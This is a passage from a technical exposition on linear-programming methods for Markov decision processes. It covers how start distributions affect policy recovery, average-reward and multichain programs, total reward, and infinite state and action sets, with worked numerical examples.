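The value program does not reliably fill in the missing action. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out for the constrained version that the start distribution affects the objective but not the feasible set. With μ = (0, 1), the program minimises V(2)/2 subject to the same inequalities as before. The minimum requires V(2) = 6, and the inequalities V(1) ≥ V(2)/2 and V(2) ≥ V(1)/2 then allow any V(1) from 3 to 12, although the correct value is 3.

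Suppose we choose the action in state 1 greedily from whichever V the solver returns. Moving appears to be worth 6/2 = 3 and staying 1 + V(1)/2, so we move if V(1) is below 4 and wrongly stay if it is above 4.

At V(1) = 12 the greedy choice can also fail in state 2, where moving appears to be worth 12/2 = 6, the same as staying. If we break the tie in favour of moving, the policy becomes (stay, move), and its return from μ is 0.5 instead of 3. This can happen in practice because the feasible region's corners (3, 6) and (12, 6) are now both optimal, and a simplex solver may return either.

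Every solution V of the value program equals V* in the states that an optimal policy visits from μ. The two functions agree in the start states because V is never below V* and both give the same objective value. In the states it visits, an optimal policy uses only actions with zero slack under both functions, so V(s) − V*(s) is γ times the average of the same difference over the next states. Since the difference is never negative, if it is zero in s, it is zero in every next state. Errors can therefore occur only in states that no optimal policy visits from μ, and they are overestimates, which make actions leading to those states look too good.

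### Two repairs

The easiest fix is to solve the program with a μ that is positive in every state, such as the uniform distribution, regardless of where the process starts. With μ = (1/2, 1/2), the resulting policy is again (move, stay), which is also optimal for runs that start in state 2.

The occupancy measure x from this calculation is valid only for the artificial start distribution, as *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* also warns. Here x is (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0), with return 2.25. The real process starts in state 2, so the same policy has occupancy measure (0, 0, 1, 0) and return 3.

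The other repair keeps the original μ. It uses the recovered policy in the states that policy visits and a greedy action under V* in every other state. All of these actions have zero slack under V*, so the completed policy's value function is V*.

We can find V* by starting from any solution of the value program and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. From (12, 6) this gives (7, 6), (4.5, 6), (3.25, 6) and then (3, 6). The values of the visited states are already correct and do not change, so we only need to update the others.

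### Very small start probabilities

In exact arithmetic, any positive start probability is enough. But numerical solvers accept small constraint violations, so a start probability below the solver's tolerance may have no effect.

For example, let μ = (ε, 1 − ε). The vector (0, 0, 1 + ε, −ε) satisfies both flow equations and violates only nonnegativity, because its last entry is −ε. If ε = 10⁻⁸ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, a solver can accept this vector as feasible. The corresponding value function is (12, 6), the misleading corner.

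The error also barely changes the objective. The policy (stay, stay) has return 3 − 2ε and (move, stay) has return 3 − 1.5ε, a difference of only 5 × 10⁻⁹, although their values from state 1 differ by 1.

The bound from the previous section guarantees a loss of at most δ from state s if the normalised return is within (1 − γ)μ(s)δ of the optimum. With 20 states, γ = 0.99, a uniform μ and δ = 0.01, this tolerance is 5 × 10⁻⁶. The smallest start probability determines the accuracy needed to cover all states, which is a good reason to use uniform weights. With uniform weights, we can also multiply the right-hand sides of the flow equations by |S|/(1 − γ) to make every start term 1. This multiplies x by the same factor and leaves the recovered policy unchanged.

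### Why policy gradient methods use the same condition

Policy gradient methods improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises the return fastest. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the derivative of the return with respect to each action probability:

∂(μ·V^π)/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s,a) / (1 − γ),

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a once in s and then following π. If the policy never visits s, the derivative is zero, and the method does not change the policy there.

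This problem is more serious than the ambiguity in the linear program, because the method can miss the best return from μ itself. Suppose every run starts in state 1 and the current policy is (stay, move), which earns 2 from state 1. Moving out of state 1 is worth only 0.5, because the policy leaves state 2 immediately. Staying in state 2 would be worth 3.5 instead of 1, but state 2 has zero occupancy, so the derivative with respect to the policy there is zero. The method stops at 2, although the optimum is 3, which the occupancy program finds from the same start distribution. Bhandari and Russo describe the same trap in a longer chain of states, where always moving left is a local optimum.

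Convergence proofs use positive start probabilities to rule out such traps. Let d* be the state occupancy of an optimal policy π*, d^π that of the current policy, and A(s,a) the advantage under the current policy. The performance difference lemma gives

(1 − γ) μ·(V* − V^π) = Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a π*(a|s) A(s,a) ≤ max_s [ d*(s)/d^π(s) ] × Σ_s d^π(s) max_a A(s,a).

The last sum is, up to a factor 1 − γ, the largest gain that the gradient predicts for any change of policy. If the ratio is finite and the predicted gain is zero, the policy is optimal. Since d^π(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s), the ratio has the same upper bound for every policy when μ is positive at every state.

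For the policy (stay, move) and μ = (1/2, 1/2), the largest ratio is 3 and the sum is 1/4 × 2.5 = 0.625. The bound is 3 × 0.625 = 1.875, and the true loss is 1.5. If every run starts in state 1, the sum is 0 but the ratio is infinite, so the inequality gives no bound.

Even when every state has positive occupancy, very small occupancies can make the policy gradient tiny at a policy that is far from optimal. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyses a chain of H + 2 states where every run starts at one end and the only reward is at the other. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), and the policies give every action positive probability but choose the one that leads toward the reward less than a quarter of the time. For H = 600, the paper's bounds imply a gradient smaller than 10⁻⁷¹ and a value at least 75 below the optimum.

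Convergence rates depend on μ in a similar way. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) bounds the loss after t steps by an expression with the factors 1/min μ(s) and the square of the largest ratio d*(s)/μ(s). In our example with μ = (1 − ε, ε), the optimal policy spends about half its time in state 2, so the bound grows at least as fast as 1/ε³. The method may converge much faster than this upper bound.

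*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* left open whether the condition is necessary for softmax policies, which compute positive action probabilities from unrestricted parameters. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* then gave a counterexample in which no state leads to any other. If μ omits a state, the gradient at that state is always zero, so the policy there never improves. This is the milder failure, since the resulting policy can still be optimal from μ.

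Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for convergence when the model is known. Each update assigns a weight to every state, and the sum over updates of step size times weight must be infinite for every state. A positive μ with a constant step size satisfies this, but so can a method that deliberately updates states the current policy rarely visits. In their experiments on very hard planning problems, meeting the condition was not enough for convergence in a reasonable time. They recommend that the sum grow at least in proportion to the number of updates.

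Recent analyses still tend to assume a positive μ. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to bound the ratio of occupancies. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) requires μ to be positive in every state except a terminal one, where actions don't affect the return.

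When a method learns from simulated episodes, the start distribution may also change between episodes, and positive start probabilities are then not enough. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an example in which episode k starts from a particular state-action pair with probability at most 1/(k + 2)², so with probability at least one half, no episode ever starts there. The convergence analysis therefore assumes a fixed positive lower bound on every start probability.

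## Average and total reward: where unique stationary distributions are needed

The long-run average reward of a policy is its undiscounted reward per step over an infinite run. It corresponds to γ = 1, the only case in which Müller and Montúfar assume that every policy has a unique stationary distribution. They describe this assumption as weaker than ergodicity.

At γ = 1 we replace discounted shares of time with undiscounted ones. The long-run frequency x(s,a) is the limit, as T grows, of the expected share of the first T steps that the process spends in state s with action a. The average reward is r·x. The limit exists for every stationary policy but may not exist for a history-dependent one. In the two-state process, for example, a decision maker could stay in state 1 for 10 steps, in state 2 for 100, in state 1 for 1,000 and so on, so that the share of time in state 2 keeps swinging between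 about 1/11 and 10/11. Luo and Pappas handle such policies by including every limit point of the shares, and Kallenberg uses the lowest limit point of the average reward.

### What changes in the flow equations

At γ = 1 the start term (1 − γ)μ(s) is zero, which leaves

Σ_a x(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every state s′.

For a fixed policy π, the equations become (I − P_π^T) d = 0. Each column of P_π^T sums to 1, so each column of I − P_π^T sums to 0. The equations are therefore linearly dependent, and the matrix is singular for every policy. When γ < 1, the matrix I − γP_π^T is always invertible.

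Each recurrent class of a policy has its own stationary distribution, and every weighted average of these is also stationary. If there is only one class, all solutions of the stationarity equations are multiples of a single vector, and requiring the entries to sum to 1 picks out one of them. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) uses this to test a single policy. It replaces one of the equations with the requirement on the sum, and the resulting square matrix is invertible exactly when the policy has one recurrent class.

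Under (move, stay), the equation for state 1 is d(1) = 0, so d = (0, 1). Under (stay, stay), every distribution is stationary.

The long-run frequencies of (stay, stay) still depend on where the runs start. If half of them start in each state, the frequencies are (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), and if all of them start in state 1, they are (1, 0, 0, 0). Müller and Montúfar state that, for a fixed policy and start distribution, the occupancy measure converges to the long-run frequencies as γ rises to 1. So the frequencies can depend on μ at γ = 1, but the equations no longer contain μ. If every policy has a unique stationary distribution, the missing μ does not matter, because a stationary policy then has the same frequencies from every start.

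### The average-reward program

Kallenberg's 2013 article gives the program for average reward, which goes back to Manne:

maximise r·x subject to

Σ_a x(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every state s′,

Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, and x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair (s,a).

Its dual has one number g for the average reward and one number h(s) for each state:

minimise g subject to g + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) h(s′) for every pair (s,a).

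Ordinary values would be infinite without discounting. The numbers h(s) only compare states, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

In the two-state process, both flow equations reduce to x(1, move) = x(2, move), since the process must leave each state as often as it enters it. The feasible set is a triangle with vertices (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The rewards there are 1, 3 and 0, so the optimum is 3, at (0, 0, 1, 0). The four deterministic policies earn:

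| Policy | Average reward from state 1 | Average reward from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | 1 | 3 |
| (move, stay) | 3 | 3 |
| (stay, move) | 1 | 1 |
| (move, move) | 0 | 0 |

The value 3 is correct for both starts, but the solution has zero frequency in state 1, so the recovery formula gives 0/0 there. Leaving state 1 earns 3 per step in the long run and staying earns 1, so an arbitrary choice can lose two thirds of the reward. With discounting, we fixed this by making μ positive everywhere, but we can't do that here because μ is no longer in the program.

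The dual does not reliably give the missing action either. Its optimal solutions have g = 3 and any h(1) and h(2) that differ by at most 3. Moving out of state 1 has zero slack only if h(2) = h(1) + 3. With h = (0, 0), moving has slack 3 and staying has slack 2, so choosing the action with the smaller slack means staying in state 1.

In the discounted polytope, (stay, stay) has its own vertex, which it loses in the limit as γ rises to 1. With μ = (1/2, 1/2), the corners of the kite for (move, stay) and (stay, move) are (0, (1 − γ)/2, (1 + γ)/2, 0) and ((1 + γ)/2, 0, 0, (1 − γ)/2). As γ rises to 1, they approach (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). The corner for (stay, stay) remains at (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), which is the midpoint of the side between those limits, so the kite flattens into the triangle.

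The midpoint also shows that stationary policies no longer achieve every feasible vector. Suppose every run starts in state 1. A stationary policy that never leaves state 1 has frequencies (1, 0, 0, 0). One that sometimes leaves state 1 but never leaves state 2 has (0, 0, 1, 0), because every run eventually settles in state 2. If the policy sometimes leaves both states, runs keep moving between them, so moving has positive frequency. None of these policies achieves the midpoint (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0).

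A time-dependent policy can achieve (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) by tossing a coin at the first step to decide whether to move, then staying at every later step. Stationary policies can come arbitrarily close. Moving with probability ε in both states gives ((1 − ε)/2, ε/2, (1 − ε)/2, ε/2), but at ε = 0 the frequencies jump to (1, 0, 0, 0).

### Irreducible, unichain, communicating and multichain processes

How much the program gives us depends on which states the policies can connect. Kallenberg's 2013 article distinguishes these cases:

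| Process | Condition | Optimal value of the program | Policy read from a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | every deterministic policy has all states in one recurrent class | correct | optimal |
| Unichain | every deterministic policy has one recurrent class, plus possibly transient states | correct | optimal, with any action in states of zero frequency |
| Communicating | for any two states, some deterministic policy can lead from one to the other | correct | optimal only in states of positive frequency |
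| Multichain in general | some policies may have several recurrent classes | the best average reward over all start states | optimal only in states of positive frequency |

The categories overlap. The two-state process is both communicating and multichain.

**Irreducible processes.** The recovered policy never leaves the set of states with positive d(s). In an irreducible process that set contains every state, so the recovery formula applies everywhere. The recovered policy has only one stationary distribution, so its frequencies must be x. The proof is the same as for discounted rewards, except for the reason for uniqueness.

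The condition is stated only for deterministic policies, but it covers randomised ones too. If a randomised policy had two recurrent classes, we could pick one of the actions it uses in each state, and the resulting deterministic policy could not leave either class. Kallenberg's 1983 book proves that, under this condition, stationary policies and feasible vectors match one to one, with deterministic policies at the vertices.

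**Unichain processes.** Kallenberg credits this result to Denardo (1970). Some states may now have zero frequency, and the recovered policy can take any action in them. Once the policy enters the set of states with positive frequency, it never leaves, so this set contains a recurrent class. Because the process is unichain, the policy has no other recurrent class, so every run eventually enters this one and earns the optimal average reward.

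For example, suppose that trying to stay in state 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the process to state 2. The process is now unichain. The program still returns (0, 0, 1, 0), and both actions in state 1 lead to a long-run average reward of 3. However, a run that starts in state 1 and tries to stay there takes 10 steps on average to reach state 2, and on average loses 17 in total reward compared with moving at once. This one-time loss does not affect the long-run average.

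Luo and Pappas show that, in unichain processes, for every start distribution, the feasible set of the average-reward program is exactly the set of achievable state-action frequencies. They add that policies and frequencies do not match one to one, because a policy can choose any action in states with zero frequency.

Tsitsiklis proved in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that deciding whether a Markov decision process violates the unichain condition is NP-complete. We can quickly verify that a given policy has two recurrent classes, but no known polynomial-time method always finds such a policy when one exists, and such a method would prove P = NP. By contrast, Kallenberg notes that checking whether a process is irreducible or communicating is computationally easy.

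*On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives polynomial algorithms for unichain classification when the process has a state that is recurrent under every deterministic policy, or a state that it never leaves under some action, such as state 2 of our example.

*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) calls the unichain condition too stringent for processes with deterministic transitions. Such a process is unichain only if every two cycles in its graph share a state, so it is not unichain if two of its states each have an action that stays there. A larger process built from smaller unichain ones can also fail the condition.

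In a communicating process, the best average reward is the same from every starting state, because the decision maker can always reach the best part of the process. The linear program therefore gives the correct value, but its solution may not show how to reach that part from other states.

Kallenberg shows this with three states in a row. Staying earns 2 in state 1, 3 in state 2 and 4 in state 3. Moving right earns 0 from state 1 and 1 from state 2, and moving left earns 1 from state 2 and 2 from state 3. The only optimal deterministic policy moves right until it reaches state 3 and stays there, for an average of 4. The program gives the value 4, and its only solution puts all the frequency on staying in state 3. The solution therefore doesn't determine the actions in states 1 and 2, and only one of the six possible combinations, moving right in both, is optimal. Staying in state 1 earns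 an average of 2, and going back and forth between states 1 and 2 earns an average of 1/2.

Kallenberg gives the dual solution g = 4 and h = (0, 3, 5). Moving right has slack 1 in both state 1 and state 2, so a search for zero slack does not find it. Staying in state 2 also has slack 1. With the dual solution h = (0, 4, 7), moving right would have zero slack in both states, but a solver need not return that solution.

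Two repairs work for communicating processes, and the first is a search. The actions in states with positive frequency are optimal, so we keep them. Starting with the set of these states, we repeatedly find a state outside the set with an action that can lead into it, choose that action, and add the state to the set. In the three-state example, this picks moving right in state 2 and then moving right in state 1. The search finds such a state until every state is in the set, because in a communicating process some action always leads into the set. Kallenberg states that the search also works whenever every optimal deterministic policy has a single recurrent class.

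The simple method can fail even when one optimal policy has a single recurrent class. In another of Kallenberg's examples, staying in state 2 or in state 3 earns 1, and every other action earns 0. State 1 leads only to state 2, state 2 can lead back to state 1, and state 3 can lead to state 2. An optimal solution of the program may put all the frequency on staying in state 3. States 1 and 2 can never reach state 3, so the search finds no action for state 2. Kallenberg's 1983 book points out that Denardo and Fox had claimed the simple method would work in this case. Solving the program again for the remaining states fixes the problem.

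The other repair solves extra linear equations for the traffic from the start states to the states with positive frequency. The general multichain program below is based on this idea.

We can use discounting instead of a repair. Kallenberg's book includes the known result that some deterministic policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, and that this policy is also optimal for average reward. The discounted program with a positive μ gives the right policy for every γ above 2/3 in the three-state example and above 1/3 in the two-state process. In general, we do not know in advance how close γ must be to 1. The start terms (1 − γ)μ(s) also shrink as γ rises, which brings back the numerical trouble with very small start probabilities.

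### The multichain program

If some states cannot reach others, the optimal average reward can depend on the starting state. For example, if we remove both move actions from the two-state process, a process that starts in state 1 earns 1 per step and one that starts in state 2 earns 3, but the average-reward program still returns 3.

Denardo and Fox (1968) proposed a larger program with a second set of variables y(s,a) and positive weights β(s) that sum to 1:

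maximise r·x subject to, for every state s′,

Σ_a x(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) x(s,a),

Σ_a x(s′,a) + Σ_a y(s′,a) = β(s′) + Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) y(s,a),

x(s,a) ≥ 0 and y(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair (s,a).

The weights β act as an initial distribution. The variables x describe where the process spends its time in the long run, and y describes the flow that moves the initial probability mass there. Summing the second set of equations cancels the y terms, so the entries of x sum to 1 without a separate constraint.

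The dual has an average reward g(s) for each state:

minimise β·g subject to, for every pair (s,a),

g(s) ≥ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) g(s′),

g(s) + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) h(s′).

The first inequality requires that, for every action, the expected value of g at the next state is at most g(s). Denardo and Fox showed that the optimal g(s) is the best average reward from s. If this reward is the same for all states, the first inequality holds with equality for every state and action, and the dual reduces to the smaller one with a single g.

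Without move actions and with β = (1/2, 1/2), the only feasible x is (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0). Its objective value is 2, and the dual gives g = (1, 3), the correct average reward for each state.

Now put the move actions back. The equations for y are

x(1, stay) + x(1, move) + y(1, move) = 1/2 + y(2, move)

x(2, stay) + x(2, move) + y(2, move) = 1/2 + y(1, move).

The variables y(1, stay) and y(2, stay) cancel because staying moves no mass between states. The optimal x is again (0, 0, 1, 0). The vertex with this x has y(1, move) = 1/2 and all other y equal to 0, because half of the start mass is in state 1 and must move to state 2. The positive y(1, move) supplies the missing action in state 1, which is to move.

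The same number appears in the discounted program, where x(1, move) = (1 − γ)/2 for the policy (move, stay). This entry goes to 0 as γ rises to 1, but dividing it by 1 − γ gives 1/2 for every γ < 1. In this example, y(1, move) is the expected number of times a run moves out of state 1 before it settles in state 2. In Kallenberg's three-state example, y also gives expected numbers of moves. With weights of 1/3 on each state, y is 1/3 for moving right from state 1 and 2/3 for moving right from state 2, since state 2 also receives the runs from state 1.

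### Recovering a policy in the multichain case

Hordijk and Kallenberg (1979) proved that a single optimal vertex (x, y) of this program is enough to find an optimal policy. The policy uses any action with x(s,a) > 0 in each state with d(s) > 0, and any action with y(s,a) > 0 in every other state. It is deterministic and optimal from every starting state.

The rule always finds an action. If d(s) = 0, the second set of equations implies that the total of y in s is at least β(s), which is positive. The proof in Kallenberg's book then has three steps:

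1. By complementary slackness, the chosen actions satisfy the dual inequalities with equality where the optimality argument needs them. In states with d(s) > 0, this includes the inequality that contains the reward.
2. The policy never leaves the set of states with d(s) > 0. If it did, the flow equations would give positive frequency to a state outside the set.
3. Every run eventually enters this set. Suppose instead that the policy never leaves some group of m states outside it. The y columns of the chosen actions then have nonzero entries only in the m equations of the group, and the entries in each column sum to 0. The m columns are therefore linearly dependent, which is impossible for positive variables at a vertex.

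The last step fails for solutions that are not vertices. In the two-state process, we can set y(1, stay) = 5 and keep y(1, move) = 1/2, since y(1, stay) cancels out of the equations. This solution is also optimal, but the rule would allow staying in state 1. Kallenberg's book shows that any optimal solution gives an optimal policy if we randomise in proportion to y. Here that policy leaves state 1 with probability 1/11 at each step, so the process eventually reaches state 2 with probability 1.

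Before 1979, the known method was more complicated. The method in Derman's 1970 book, which built on Denardo and Fox, was to solve the dual program, group the states by which inequalities held with equality, and then solve a second linear program for one of the groups. The single program is about twice the size of the average-reward program. With 20 states and 10 actions, it has 400 variables and 40 equations, against 200 variables and 21 equations.

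### Where solutions and policies still do not match

For discounted reward, the policy recovered from any feasible x has exactly the return r·x. In the multichain program, the recovered policy's return can differ greatly from r·x, even when x is nearly optimal. In the two-state process, take x = (0.01, 0, 0.99, 0) with y(1, move) = 0.49 and all other y equal to 0. The equations hold, and the objective is 2.98, just below the optimum of 3. But x is positive in state 1, and only for staying, so the recovered policy is (stay, stay). It earns 1 from state 1 and 3 from state 2, an average of 2.

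This happens because, as Kallenberg's book explains, the states with positive x in any feasible solution are exactly the recurrent states of the recovered policy. Even a tiny positive frequency for staying in state 1 therefore makes the policy stay there forever. The solution corresponds to a different plan, in which 1% of all runs stay in state 1 and the other runs that start there move once. A solver that stops slightly short of the optimum can return such a solution, so a small gap in the objective does not guarantee a good policy.

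The same example shows that different solutions can give the same policy. For any p with 0 < p ≤ 1/2, the solution x = (p, 0, 1 − p, 0), with y(1, move) = 1/2 − p and the other y equal to 0, gives (stay, stay).

A suboptimal solution can also yield an optimal policy, as a three-state example in Kallenberg's 2013 article shows. States 1 and 2 form a cycle that earns 1/2 per step, and state 3 is absorbing and earns nothing. State 1 also has an action that leads to state 3. With equal weights β, the optimum is 1/3. A solution that sends half of the mass of states 1 and 2 to state 3 has an objective of only 1/6, but the recovered policy follows the cycle and is optimal. This happens because the recovery rule uses only the x entries in states 1 and 2, not the y entries that move mass out of them.

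Vertices do not always correspond to deterministic policies either. In another of Kallenberg's examples, state 3 can lead to state 1 or state 2, and both lead back to state 3. Both cycles have average reward 2.5. With β = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), one optimal vertex gives frequency 1/4 to each of the four state-action pairs. State 3 then has two actions with positive frequency, so the recovered stationary policy chooses between them at random. Conversely, some deterministic policies, such as (stay, stay) in the flattened kite, have frequencies that are not vertices.

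Kallenberg's book groups all solutions that give the same policy and computes one representative of each group from the policy, which restores a one-to-one match between policies and representatives. For (stay, stay) with β = (1/2, 1/2), the representative is x = (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) with y = 0, and its objective value is 2, the policy's true average reward.

Although the match with policies fails, Kallenberg reports that the x parts of the program's feasible solutions are exactly the long-run frequencies that some policy, possibly history-dependent, can achieve from the start distribution β. For example, if runs start in state 1, then β = (1, 0), and setting y(1, move) = 1/2 gives x = (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), the vector that only a time-dependent policy achieved.

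### Total reward without discounting

The undiscounted total reward is the plain sum of all rewards in a run. It suits processes that end, such as the sale of a house. The transition probabilities of a state-action pair may now sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the process ends, which under discounting was always 1 − γ. The program is

maximise r·x subject to

Σ_a x(s′,a) = μ(s′) + Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every state s′, and x(s,a) ≥ 0,

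where x(s,a) is now the expected number of times the decision maker takes action a in state s, so its entries no longer sum to 1. If the process can never end, the program has no solution, because adding up the equations gives total = 1 + total.

Suppose we change the two-state process so that moving out of state 2 ends it. The equations become x(1, move) = μ(1) and x(2, move) = 1. They do not contain x(1, stay) or x(2, stay), so both can be as large as we like. With the usual rewards, the program is correctly unbounded, because a policy that stays in state 2 with probability 1 − 1/n stays there n − 1 times on average and earns 3(n − 1), which grows without limit as n increases. Kallenberg's book has a similar example, in which the process is sure to end under every policy in a sequence but the policies' returns have no upper limit.

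The program can also be unbounded when no policy has a positive total reward. Suppose that every run starts in state 2 and that staying there now has reward −1. The best plan is to leave at once, for a total reward of 0. No run can reach state 1, because leaving state 2 ends the process. But staying in state 1 still has reward 1 in the program, and x(1, stay) can be arbitrarily large without violating the equations, so the program is unbounded.

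Unreachable loops can also make an impossible requirement look feasible. In a three-state example in Kallenberg's book, every run starts in state 3 and stays there until it ends. An added constraint requires an average of at least half a visit per run to a certain action in state 1. No policy can satisfy this constraint, but the linear program still has a feasible solution, in which states 1 and 2 each send half a visit to the other.

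If μ is positive everywhere, runs can start in any state, so every loop can be reached. Kallenberg proves that the feasible solutions then correspond one to one with the stationary policies that terminate with probability 1, and that the vertices correspond to the deterministic ones. The program can still be unbounded if some of these policies have arbitrarily high returns.

A stronger condition is that the process is sure to end under every policy. In a finite process, this puts an upper bound on the expected number of steps, prevents the program from being unbounded, and allows μ to be zero in some states. To check the condition, we can give every step a reward of 1, use a positive μ, and relax the flow equations so that the occupancy leaving a state is at most what enters it. Kallenberg proves that this program has a finite optimum exactly when the process is sure to end under every policy.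 Alternatively, we can compute the highest probability, over all policies and starting states, that the process is still running after as many steps as there are states. The condition holds exactly when this probability is below 1.

Under this condition, total reward behaves like discounted reward. Let w(s) be the largest expected number of steps from s until the end, and let W be the largest of these numbers. Taking any action uses up one step, so

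Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) w(s′) ≤ w(s) − 1 ≤ (1 − 1/W) w(s).

The earlier uniqueness proof works again if we weight each state by w(s) and use the factor 1 − 1/W in place of γ. If we treat the original two-state process with γ = 1/2 as one that ends with probability 1/2 after each step, then w is 2 in both states and the factor is 1/2, the same as γ.

The total-reward program excludes policies that never end, even if they are better. Suppose staying earns 0 in both states and ending the process earns −1. The program's optimum is −1, but staying forever earns 0. For processes without positive rewards, Kallenberg first solves an average-reward problem, whose solution helps to find the states in which a policy can continue forever with zero reward. These states then count as ends, and the total-reward program finds the best way to reach them from the other states.

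## When sets are infinite, states are hidden or transitions are uncertain

With discounting, the two programs work for every finite process, however its states are connected. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the decision maker sees the current state and knows the transition probabilities. If any one of these assumptions fails, a weaker result still holds.

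### Infinitely many actions

Take a process with one state and actions n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action n earns 1 − 1/n. An occupancy measure x is then any probability distribution over the actions, and its normalised return is

r·x = 1 − Σ x(n)/n.

Suppose an MDP has one state and actions n = 1, 2, …, where action n earns reward 1 − 1/n. The occupancy program maximizes Σ x(n)(1 − 1/n) over nonnegative x that sum to 1. Always choosing action n gives 1 − 1/n, so the supremum is 1, but no x attains it. The value program does have a solution. With γ = 1/2, it minimizes V/2 subject to V ≥ 1 − 1/n + V/2 for all n. These inequalities hold exactly when V ≥ 2, so the minimum is 1, at V = 2.

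The two programs have the same value, but we cannot read off an optimal policy. At V = 2, action n has slack 2 − (1 − 1/n) − 1 = 1/n, which is positive for every n, so no action is greedy. For every ε > 0, though, some action has a return within ε of the optimal value.

For infinite linear programs, Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre distinguish between the primal and dual having equal optimal values and a program attaining its optimum. Finding an optimal policy requires a program to attain its optimum, which equal values do not guarantee. In finite linear programs with a finite optimum, both properties always hold.

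One fix is to add a limiting action that earns 1. The action set is then compact, meaning that every sequence of actions has a subsequence that converges to an action in the set. The reward must also be upper semicontinuous, meaning that it may jump up at a limit but not down. If the limiting action earned 0 instead, the set would still be compact, but there would be no best action.

The transitions need a similar continuity condition. Suppose the discount factor is 1/2, and action n gives a reward of −1/n and leads to a state that earns 1 forever, while the limiting action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state that earns 0 forever. The action set is compact and the rewards are continuous, but no policy is optimal. Action n has a discounted total of 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1, but no policy reaches 1 because the next state changes abruptly at the limiting action.

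For more general sets, such as positions on a line, the sums in the flow equations become integrals. The equations must hold for every measurable set B of states:

x(B × all actions) = (1 − γ)μ(B) + γ ∫ P(B|s,a) dx(s,a).

*Measurized Markov Decision Processes* restates conditions from Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre's 1996 book under which the main results return:

- The reward is upper semicontinuous and bounded above. In each state, the actions that earn at least c form a compact set, for every number c.
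- Transitions are continuous. In the weak version, the expected value of f at the next state varies continuously with the current state and action, for every bounded continuous function f. The strong version requires this for every bounded measurable f.
- Some policy has a finite value from every state.

An action set can satisfy the condition on actions without being compact. If action n earned −n, then for any number c only finitely many actions would earn more than c, and action 1 would be the best. The failing example violates the condition because every action from 2 onwards earns at least 1/2, and these actions have no limit in the set.

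Under these conditions some deterministic policy is optimal, the two programs have equal optimal values, and the occupancy program attains its optimum. A solution of the value program equals the optimal value function except possibly on a set of states with zero probability under the start distribution μ. In a finite process, this exception disappears if μ gives every state positive probability. No μ can do this on a continuous line, because a distribution can't give positive probability to each of uncountably many points.

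### Infinitely many states

Infinitely many states cause trouble even when there is nothing to decide. Consider a chain in which state s always leads to state s + 1, every reward is 0, and every run starts in state 0. The true value is 0 everywhere. The value program minimises (1 − γ)V(0) subject to V(s) ≥ γV(s + 1). For any c > 0, the function

V(s) = −cγ^(−s)

satisfies every inequality with equality, and its objective is −(1 − γ)c. Since c can be as large as we like, the program is unbounded below. The only occupancy measure of the chain, x(s) = (1 − γ)γ^s, has return 0, so even weak duality fails.

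The proof of the gap identity fails here because the remainder of its telescoping sum, γⁿV(sₙ), equals −c at every step instead of going to zero. If we allow only bounded functions V, the remainder goes to zero and the program has the correct minimum of 0.

Boundedness is too strict when rewards grow. Suppose that state s of the chain earns s. With γ = 1/2 the true value is V(s) = 2s + 2, so no bounded function satisfies the inequalities. A growth condition handles this case. Choose a weight w(s) ≥ 1 for each state and allow every V with |V(s)| ≤ C·w(s) for some constant C, provided that the rewards satisfy a bound of the same kind and that

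Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) ≤ β w(s), with γβ < 1.

Discounting then shrinks the expected weight faster than the transitions increase it. After n steps the remainder is at most C(γβ)ⁿw(s₀), which goes to zero, so the Bellman equation has one solution among the allowed functions. In the chain, w(s) = 1.5^s works with β = 1.5. It allows the true solution, 2s + 2, and excludes the false ones, which grow like 2^s. If state s earned 2^s, every value would be infinite, and no choice of weight would change that. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* uses bounded functions for simplicity and notes that most of its results extend to functions bounded by a weight.

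The occupancy program can also have false solutions. Suppose we reverse the chain, so that state s leads to state s − 1 and state 0 leads to itself. Then any solution of the flow equations remains a solution if, for any k > 0, we add kγ^(−s) in every state s ≥ 1 and k/(1 − γ) in state 0. The extra flow comes in from infinitely far away, and if state 0 earns a reward, the objective grows without limit as k increases. In a finite process, adding up the equations forces the total to be 1, but here an infinite total also satisfies the resulting equation. So with infinitely many states we must require x to have a finite total, which then has to be 1.

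For long-run average cost, Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre show that the program over frequencies has a solution and the same value as its dual. The dual reaches its optimum if a suitable sequence of near-optimal functions exists. They also approximate the infinite program by finite ones, which keep finitely many combined constraints, relax the equations to inequalities and use finitely many variables. The optimal values converge, but they note that convergence of the policies needs a separate method.

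### Extreme points and absorbing models

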